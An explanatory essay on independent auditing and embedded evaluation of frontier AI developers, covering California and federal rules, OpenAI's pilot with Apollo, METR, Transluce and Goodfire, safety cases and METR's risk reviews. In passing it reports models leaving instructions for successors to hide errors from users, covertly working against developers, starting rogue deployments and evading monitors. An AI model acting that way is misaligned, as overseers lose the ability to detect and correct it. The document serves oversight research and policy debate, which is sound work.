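SB 53, California's first law on frontier models, dates from 2025. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, it requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report specified critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to hire any.

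On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the evaluators themselves. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register. From 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without being on it. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a legal summary, an auditor registers by giving the state a description of its services, a list of any accreditations it holds and a standard operating procedure that refers to recognised standards, including those of ISO. It must keep audit reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. It may not:

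- conduct an audit where a financial, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity
- evaluate its own earlier work
- assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit

These rules cover conflicts of interest more thoroughly than skill. Auditors must list their accreditations but don't have to earn any, so an auditor could apparently complete the paperwork without showing that it can find a dangerous capability. The rules also define a covered audit fairly narrowly, as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. That definition would probably cover an auditor checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but it might not cover a non-profit measuring whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, even though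 many people would call that an audit too.

The other law, SB 813, adds a voluntary tier of independent verification organisations (IVOs) accredited by the state. Neither law requires a developer to get an audit, but under one of them an audit can help reduce a developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm. This could bring evaluators plenty of work, but it also gives developers a reason to look for the least demanding audit that a court would accept. Much therefore depends on how strict the state is about accreditation. An executive order of 18 September directed the responsible agency to publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

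Illinois did not wait for California's system of auditors before requiring audits. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit suits a company's procedures better than its individual models, since a developer may release several models between audits. It is more like auditing a car manufacturer's update process than approving a particular car. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closer to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to hire an auditor.

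### What the California experts recommended

Newsom's September order also asked a group of four experts whether state law should go further. One option they had to consider was requiring developers to accept a verification organisation on site, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The experts were Jason Goldman and Alondra Nelson, both former White House officials, and the professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich. Newsom published their recommendations on 18 November.

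The group wants the state, rather than the companies, to set baseline standards. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (CalMatters) adds that the state would license verification organisations and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical expertise. The group also wants the state to consider having officials assign evaluators to developers, so that developers no longer hire their own.

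An evaluator that is too harsh may lose access to the developer, while one that is too lenient may face only embarrassment years later. Revocable licences would change these incentives, because a lenient evaluator could lose its business. But state officials would need enough expertise to recognise a lenient evaluation, and they would be competing with everyone else to hire the same scarce specialists.

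The group also recommends a surcharge on the fees that developers pay auditors, which would fund CalCompute, a public cloud computing service. All of these recommendations need legislation, and California's legislators could not introduce new bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for artificial intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company agrees to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord says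 only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The accord calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" but doesn't define independence or require any qualification. Under that wording, an accounting firm, a research non-profit and a newly founded start-up could all qualify. The accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

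The auditor's task is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If it intends to check 1% of what its agents do, an auditor could truthfully confirm that it does so. The accord gives the auditor no explicit duty to ask whether 1% is enough, or whether the model is safe to release.

The dates came later, when members of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump had announced in October, met the companies on 3 December to discuss putting the accord into practice. According to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board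 committees meet by then to review compliance. An auditor hired on time could start work a month before those standards exist. The deadlines are not legally binding.

The government may take further action. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The task force's report on AI's risks and opportunities is due 120 days after its creation, in early February 2027. Congress is also considering the FRONTIER Act, which provides for verification organisations at the federal level.

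### Who pays and who chooses

Funding for outside evaluation grew quickly in 2026. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. The new figure is about five times as large, but the two are not strictly comparable because donors may spread a commitment over several years. Both are small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that the leading developers have raised.

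METR tries to avoid conflicts of interest by refusing money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. It relies mainly on philanthropy, with a small contract from the European AI Office. However, it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies and can study an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, so it could still lose access by displeasing them. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

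The quickest arrangement is for the developer to choose and pay the evaluator. In September Anthropic announced that it would embed staff from Faculty to test its safeguards and examine how its models behave. It said it would pay for the work directly because the work was important and urgent. This arrangement needs no new law or agency, and the company that creates the risk bears the cost. Evaluators can also expand as developers order more work, whereas a non-profit has to raise the money first.

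The objection to letting developers choose their evaluator is that they can take their business elsewhere. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, the policy non-profit behind the IVO model, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep developers' favour. To limit the damage, a letter signed by more than 200 researchers and evaluators asks developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts, and to give several groups the same access as the developer's own safety staff. An evaluator that overlooks a serious problem then risks another group finding it.

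Developers could also pay a pooled levy into a common fund that pays the evaluators. Siegel-Singh favours a pool funded by both companies and governments, and Anthropic says that funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long run. No single company could then punish an unwelcome report by stopping payment. But somebody has to decide how much each developer owes and who runs the fund. With only about five frontier developers, a fund that they controlled would still depend on them as a group. A levy also achieves less if each developer can still pick its evaluator, because evaluators that want more work still have to please the developer.

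The state could instead pay the evaluator, choose it, or do both. If officials assign the work, an evaluator gains little by pleasing the developer. The state can also send a different evaluator next time, so evaluator and developer are less likely to become too close. But public budgets can shrink after an election, and officials may send an evaluator who has never seen the developer's systems and spends the first two weeks of a month-long assessment learning them. Officials may also prefer evaluators who don't cause political trouble.

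Pollution control offers some experimental evidence on how to choose and pay outside evaluators. Factories in Gujarat, India, normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others might repeat their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the pool, the assignment or the repeat checks. Repeat checks also work better for smoke than for AI models, because inspectors have an agreed way to measure smoke.

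The result still favours California's idea of assigning evaluators over a levy alone. Assignment would cost the state less than building a full testing institute, since developers could keep paying the evaluators while officials chose them. But an assigned evaluator would still have the dependence that Saurous described, because it needs the developer's logs, systems and staff. A developer that dislikes the choice can be slow to provide these unless the law or a contract specifies what it must provide.

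## Agreeing what the evaluator may see and publish

The developer controls the model, the logs and the building, whoever chooses the evaluator. The law often doesn't specify how much of this an outsider may see. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The developer and the evaluator therefore usually settle the question by contract, often before the evaluator knows what it will need.

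### What each level of access can show

The claim in the invented case is that a model with its safeguards on completes at most 10% of 200 hard cyber tasks. This example shows what an evaluator gains at each level.

The lowest level is the public interface, which gives the evaluator the same access as a paying customer. The evaluator can run the 200 tasks itself, and if the model completes 60 of them, the claim is false. If the model completes 15, the evaluator can't tell whether the model failed the other 185 because it lacked the skill or because a classifier blocked it. The evaluator also has to trust that the developer served it the same version other customers get.

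Testing the model with its safeguards off shows whether a low score comes from lack of skill or from the safeguards blocking it. If the score rises to 45%, the developer's claim may still be true, but it depends heavily on the safeguards, and the evaluator knows to concentrate on attacking them. Tests with the safeguards off can be dangerous. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a review of how it handles outside testers' requests for lowered safeguards or internet access, and of the rules for isolating and stopping a test.

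Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary. The raw text may show that a model suspected a test, or that it worked out an attack and then chose not to carry it out. Either finding would make a low score much less reassuring. But the text isn't a complete record of how the model reached its answer, so finding nothing suspicious in it is fairly weak evidence that a low score can be trusted.

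An evaluator with permission to fine-tune the model can briefly train it on tasks similar to those in the evaluation. If its score then rises sharply, the model probably had much of the skill already. Access to the weights also lets researchers study what happens inside the model while it works. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon find it hard to verify claims about loss of control, in which a developer can no longer direct or stop its own model.

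Checkpoints are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. An evaluator with checkpoints and the training data can find out whether the model was trained on the 200 tasks and when a worrying behaviour first appeared. John Steidley, chief of staff at Palisade Research, gives another use in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only someone with the training records can establish whether the developer trained it to do well on that test.

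Internal documents describe what the developer does with the model. Monitoring records and incident reports can show whether monitors cover every place where employees use the model, and what happened after an alarm. An evaluator might not learn these things even from extensive testing of the model.

The last level is conversation with staff, who know about problems that were never written down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), "They help you find your blind spots."

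An evaluator can have a high level of access without all the lower ones. For instance, anyone can download the weights of an open model, but the weights contain no information about the developer's incidents. An announcement that an evaluator had "deep access" is therefore hard to interpret until someone lists what that access included.

### The case for working inside the company

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outside groups early checkpoints to test before release. For GPT-5, it arranged external assessments of areas such as deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. These tests are useful for deciding whether to release the model to customers, but employees may already have been using it for months.

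Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise during that earlier period. A model with the wrong aims might run without authorisation on the company's computers, or tamper with the training of its successor. Risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as how it responds to worrying behaviour, and an outsider can't test those procedures through an interface.

OpenAI, for example, found in its own research that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A test of the final version could easily miss this. Later training might have removed the habit or made it less obvious, and an evaluator would need the earlier checkpoints to tell which.

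Apollo Research also points out that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught July's attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It is less certain that outsiders stationed permanently at OpenAI could have prevented the attack, although TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers think so. The investigators who spent six days on site afterwards knew which incident to examine, but they still had so much material that, according to Mother Jones, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. An evaluator trying to spot the attack in advance would have had to pick out the relevant activity from everything else the company was running.

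Embedding can also make deep access easier to grant, because the sensitive material can stay on the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues make this point in their paper on embedded assessments. They recommend that developers start with three areas: how they monitor AI agents used internally, what those agents are permitted to do, and whether the models are aligned, meaning they pursue the aims their developers intended. A single visit goes out of date for the same reason a single test does. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

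### What the companies promised

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace the development of frontier AI, starting with embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to giving these evaluators employee-level access. The same day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" for independent evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

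Researchers and evaluators responded six days later with the open letter mentioned earlier, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Several others run evaluation organisations, so they would benefit from more access, but their demands are specific enough to judge separately from who made them. Besides independence, editorial control and the same access as the developer's own safety staff (with exceptions to protect customers' data), they ask for:

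- private conversations with relevant staff
- permission to publish findings and evidence, after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property
- prompt, unfiltered communication with the company's board
- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report

The signatories want companies to standardise such conditions, and give AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, as an example. They cite work by Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adoption of it. A standard like this helps evaluators negotiate, because they can point to terms that others have already accepted. It also helps readers compare reports, provided evaluators say which terms they didn't get.

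OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles would give a developer time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and let the developer request redactions. OpenAI also wrote that access should enable assessors to "challenge our assumptions" and find risks the company may have missed. This standard is ambitious because an assessor looking for missed risks needs to see things the company hasn't thought to show it.

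Other companies have moved at different speeds. The open letter links to posts about embedding by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, but writing a post is much easier than agreeing a contract. Anthropic announced its paid arrangement with Faculty in September, yet TecnoAndroid said in November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to put the idea into practice.

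### OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI linked the work to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

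The four agreements differ considerably. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest assignment. Several entries in the table use vocabulary from AI training. Reinforcement learning is a stage in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and reward hacking means earning those rewards by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A dash in the table doesn't mean the agreement lacks that term.

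| | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Monitoring training runs, finding faults and improving alignment by studying model internals | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of its monitors, is agreed in outline | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
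| Duration | Four months, with six people | — | — | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, some staff | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning text; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
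| Staff approval | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to; Apollo can suggest others | — | — | OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part |
| Payment | — | — | METR's policy is to take no money from AI companies | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may redact confidential information | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information; no published results about internal-only models |
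| Escalation | — | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then executives and a board committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly |

Most of these people will see more than an outside tester normally does. Transluce says it will get internal information that external evaluators generally don't, but that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In a footnote reported by Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged that the scope of METR's assignment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. In that proposal, METR asked ideally for the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. METR can still set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

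Goodfire's role is the hardest to classify. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may well make models safer, but a company that helps debug a training run is poorly placed to judge the result independently.

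Of the open letter's demands, OpenAI has best met the one for variety, with four organisations working on different problems. Transluce's arrangement also meets the demands for editorial control and a route to the board. The access falls well short of what the letter asks for, and Transluce's redaction terms are broader than the letter would allow, because "other non-public information" could describe nearly everything inside the company. Protection from retaliation is harder to assess. OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, so it can't retaliate by cutting payment. But the two have yet to settle the details of a fuller assessment planned for early 2027, so Transluce will be writing its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the second.

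### The objections and OpenAI's reply

Von Arx told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where employees discuss their work. These messages may show who disagreed with the decisions recorded in formal documents, and why.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The point about standards is only partly right, since AEF-1 already sets conditions for outside evaluations and Transluce plans to report against it. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Protecting trade secrets is a better reason for starting small. AI companies worry that evaluators could take them to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws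 in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Someone who has read a company's Slack for four months can't forget it. That would justify strict rules on what evaluators take away or whom they work for next, but it is a less convincing reason to limit which employees they may question.

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, answered that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Chen said the evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Chen was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence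 decisions while talks continued.

The two accounts can be reconciled. One reinforcement learning run, however large, is only one part of one model's training. Apollo has agreed to assess four claims, and only the first is about what training encouraged. The others are that strong tests don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Records from a training run contain little information about what the models did for employees afterwards. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

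In OpenAI's favour, the announcement described Apollo's work as having two stages, so a narrow first stage doesn't prove that the second will be narrow too. Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused. Until one does, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has blocked access to necessary evidence or the two are still negotiating over the order of the work.

### Which findings can reach the public

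If an evaluator discovers that an unreleased model is hiding some of its actions from OpenAI's monitors, what the public learns depends on who the evaluator is.

Transluce could not publish the result, because its agreement allows it to publish findings only about released models. It would put the finding in the unredacted report, which goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could then press the company to act, but customers, legislators and other researchers might never hear of it. This is a serious restriction, since the dangers of internal models are one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators.

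Apollo is in a better position, since OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But OpenAI can remove confidential evidence behind the finding, so Apollo might publish a conclusion without the transcript that proves it. Readers would then have to trust Apollo, which is still better than having to trust OpenAI.

Apollo would face another obstacle if it had learned of the problem from an employee, because it can publish information from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that a monitor had been switched off for a week, Apollo could check this against the monitor's logs and report it. If it couldn't see the logs, it would need OpenAI's confirmation, so a restriction on records can become a restriction on publication. The rule has the reasonable purpose of stopping evaluators from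 publishing office rumours as findings, but it works fairly only if they have enough access to check what they hear.

Earlier exercises gave evaluators less freedom. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR first wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to study its monitoring. The Straits Times reports that they gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers of the summary could not judge how much was missing.

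Limits on the scope of an evaluation can keep a finding from the public before anyone writes a report. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited press reports that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the Hugging Face investigation and allowed data on only a single week. If those reports are right, the investigators could not have reported findings from any other week, even with complete freedom to publish.

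A developer needs some time to repair a flaw before the evaluator publishes it, because publishing a way around the developer's monitors too early could help an attacker or even a model evade them. But if the contract sets no deadline, the developer can hold up an embarrassing report until the model has been on sale for months. A fixed period, extended only for a named security problem, would largely address both concerns. The contract should also specify who decides disputes over redactions. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the board committee, which is independent of management but is still part of OpenAI's governance.

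### Publishing the refusals

Some of these agreements let evaluators disclose what they could not see or say. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something and explain how redactions weaken its case. Apollo calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and considers them an essential part of the pilot.

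Suppose Apollo asks for ten sets of logs and OpenAI refuses the three that cover internal use. Apollo still doesn't know whether a model misbehaved during internal use, and it can't tell the public what those logs contain. But it can report that it had no basis for confirming the claim about internal use. Readers then know which of OpenAI's assurances an outsider has checked, and a board member or regulator knows which logs to ask for. OpenAI also has to explain its refusal or accept the suspicion it creates.

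A published list of refusals has limits. An evaluator can't request a record it doesn't know exists, which is one reason access to staff and to ordinary company messages is so valuable. It may also stop asking for things it expects the developer to refuse, particularly if it hopes for another contract, and its short list of refusals will then be falsely reassuring. A developer can respond slowly without ever refusing, so the dates of requests and replies are worth publishing too. Even if the list is honest, readers can't tell from it whether a refusal protects a trade secret or hides a dangerous incident.

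### Employees who talk to evaluators

Employees could fill some of these gaps, but the Apollo agreement makes informal conversations difficult. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches an Apollo evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. The two sides also have to record their formal conversations, and the evaluators work on OpenAI's equipment, according to Infobae. These are ordinary precautions against leaks, but they also mean that an employee who thinks a manager is concealing a problem probably couldn't tell an evaluator without the company knowing.

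A recent dismissal may make employees more cautious. Tomek Korbak, one of the employees OpenAI has fired, had been its technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to a longer version of the NPR report in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. His role is not evidence that OpenAI dismissed him for helping them, but other employees may still wonder whether it did, and an evaluator cannot measure how much they hold back as a result.

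The open letter asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but doesn't ask the same for employees who help them. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but may not cover an informal conversation with a private evaluator. The access contract could fill this gap by letting any employee contact the evaluator confidentially about safety and forbidding the company to punish anyone for doing so in good faith. The evaluator could still check the information before publishing it and protect trade secrets in the usual way.

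Korbak has criticised the pilot, arguing that embedded auditing works only if auditors get the same access as an employee, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" and said OpenAI now wants to abandon it quietly. As a fired employee, Korbak may have his own reasons to criticise the company, but Transluce, which has no such grievance, says much the same about its access.

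## Reviewing the safety argument and the test plan

A design review should come before the test, because at that point nobody has a good result to defend. The FAA, for example, approves the plan for a landing-gear drop test before the test takes place. The best-documented outside reviews of frontier models have come after the developer had finished its safety argument and released the model.

### What the plan has to settle

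In the invented cyber case, the developer and the reviewer would need to agree on seven things in writing:

1. The claim. With its safeguards on, the model completes at most 10% of hard cyber tasks like the 200 in the test.
2. The threat. An inexperienced attacker wants to break into a power company's network.
3. The results that would count for and against the claim. Going by the 95% interval, 11 completed tasks or fewer would support it, and about 30 or more would refute it. A result in between would settle nothing, so the plan should say how many more tasks to run in that case.
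4. The tasks, including the mix of different kinds of attack and a rule for throwing out broken ones.
5. The elicitation effort, including the attempts per task and the computing budget.
6. The threshold, and the reason for choosing 10%.
7. The consequence. The plan names who delays the release if the model passes the threshold, and who has to agree before it goes ahead.

Leaving the budget vague is tempting because testing AI agents is expensive. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues report in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on one benchmark, ExploitBench. A developer that hasn't committed to a budget can stop spending while the score is still low.

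Settling these points after seeing the scores can mislead even an honest developer. Suppose the model completes 24 of the 200 tasks, or 12%. Somebody looks through the 24 and finds six that rely on flaws no longer common in real networks. Without them the score is 18 out of 194, or 9.3%, which is under the limit. Those six may have been poor tasks, but nobody searched the 176 failures for tasks that were unfairly hard. A rule written beforehand would have applied to successes and failures alike.

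Repeated runs cause a similar problem. A model with a 12% chance of success on each task would score 10% or less in about 23% of full runs. A developer that did five runs and reported only the lowest score would report 10% or less about 72% of the time. Seemingly trivial choices can also affect scores. In November 2026, Anthropic warned that results can change depending on whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answer options are arranged, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

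Without a written threshold, outsiders may not be able to tell how a developer got from its scores to its conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports on 2025 models, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as an example. An earlier model had already passed two-thirds of the practice networks in one test, so Opus 4 had presumably done well too. Anthropic said it had ruled out dangerous capabilities, but its reasoning was unclear.

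A plan fixed in advance can turn out to be wrong, for instance if the model solves tasks in a way nobody expected. The developer should be able to change the plan, provided it keeps the original, dates the change and reports the result under both versions.

### The safety case

A test plan covers only one piece of evidence. Engineers use the term "safety case" for the argument that connects all the evidence to the decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did. In 2024, Anthropic published preliminary sketches of safety cases for AI, which it said were not a commitment. The European Union's code of practice calls for a comparable document called a Model Report.

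For the invented model, the main claim might be that selling it would not significantly help an inexperienced attacker break into a power company's network. The developer could argue for this in five steps.

| Step | Developer's evidence | Where a reviewer would attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker would need the skills that the 200 tasks measure | Experts compared the tasks with past break-ins | A real attack has many stages, and the model may help with one that no task covers |
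| With safeguards on, the model completes at most 10% of such tasks | It completed 11 of 200 | Elicitation may have been weak, or the model may have recognised the test |
| Attackers will rarely get past the safeguards | Hired testers tried for two weeks and failed | With safeguards off, the model completes 45%, and customers will have much longer to try |
| A model that completes 10% adds little to existing tools | Beginners with the model did no better than beginners with a search engine | The trial was small and lasted one afternoon |
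| Customers will get the configuration that the developer tested | The configuration record matches the release | The developer plans to add a new tool next week |

The conclusion depends on all five steps. If each had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all five were right would be only 59%. If a step failed, the developer would no longer have shown that the model is safe, though the failure wouldn't prove that it is dangerous.

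A reviewer would probably spend longest on the third step, since the claim depends heavily on the safeguards. If the testers only tried single messages, they missed a common method. Anthropic points out that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. The developer could fix that by testing longer conversations, but the first step is harder to repair. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure evaluators can learn much from results beyond the specific settings they tested.

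### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic has given METR several of its safety arguments to review. The first was a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions the models might take on their own. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts, so it could see what Anthropic was withholding from the public. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. In reviews like this, METR critiques the developer's argument rather than building a separate one.

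In March 2026 METR (2026) published a similar review for Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted report. It agreed with the overall conclusion but considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about the tests of whether the model misbehaves on its own initiative. METR thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. *Scheming research*, Apollo Research's list of its assessments, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of the same model.

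METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if customers had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. A reviewer deciding before release would not have had this evidence.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also identified a gap in the argument, because AI could add to the danger by greatly speeding up AI research before fully automating it.

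METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A developer can therefore reach the right conclusion about a model for inadequate reasons. That does little harm the first time, but the same survey could reassure Anthropic about a later model that is dangerous.

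Anthropic revised its argument after the review. METR assessed the revision separately but recommends that readers consult its original review, which records the faults it found in the first version. Anthropic does not get such a review for every report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, could have requested one for the August 2026 risk report but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

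### The Frontier Risk Report

In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR made its own assessment of whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could have started a "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It covered the agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Because METR assessed companies rather than individual products, and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, it could include models that no customer had used.

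Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw reasoning text. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR combined this with its own tests, public documents and the findings of a separate exercise inside Anthropic. It then sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

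METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. It expected this robustness to increase substantially in the following months, so the finding about robustness may soon have become outdated. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR also stated publicly that, except where the report noted otherwise, no company had redacted information important to METR's conclusions. It admitted that judging importance was subjective, and that companies had removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

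The companies could not veto the public report, which METR considered an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author might do that, but METR acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies had influenced its judgement calls.

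### Starting from the developer's claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*, published on 30 September 2026, proposes that outside evaluators organise their work around specific claims and report the results publicly. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will publish one report on whether training encouraged such behaviour and another on the claims about tests, internal use and detectability. Each report will include the questions that Apollo could not assess.

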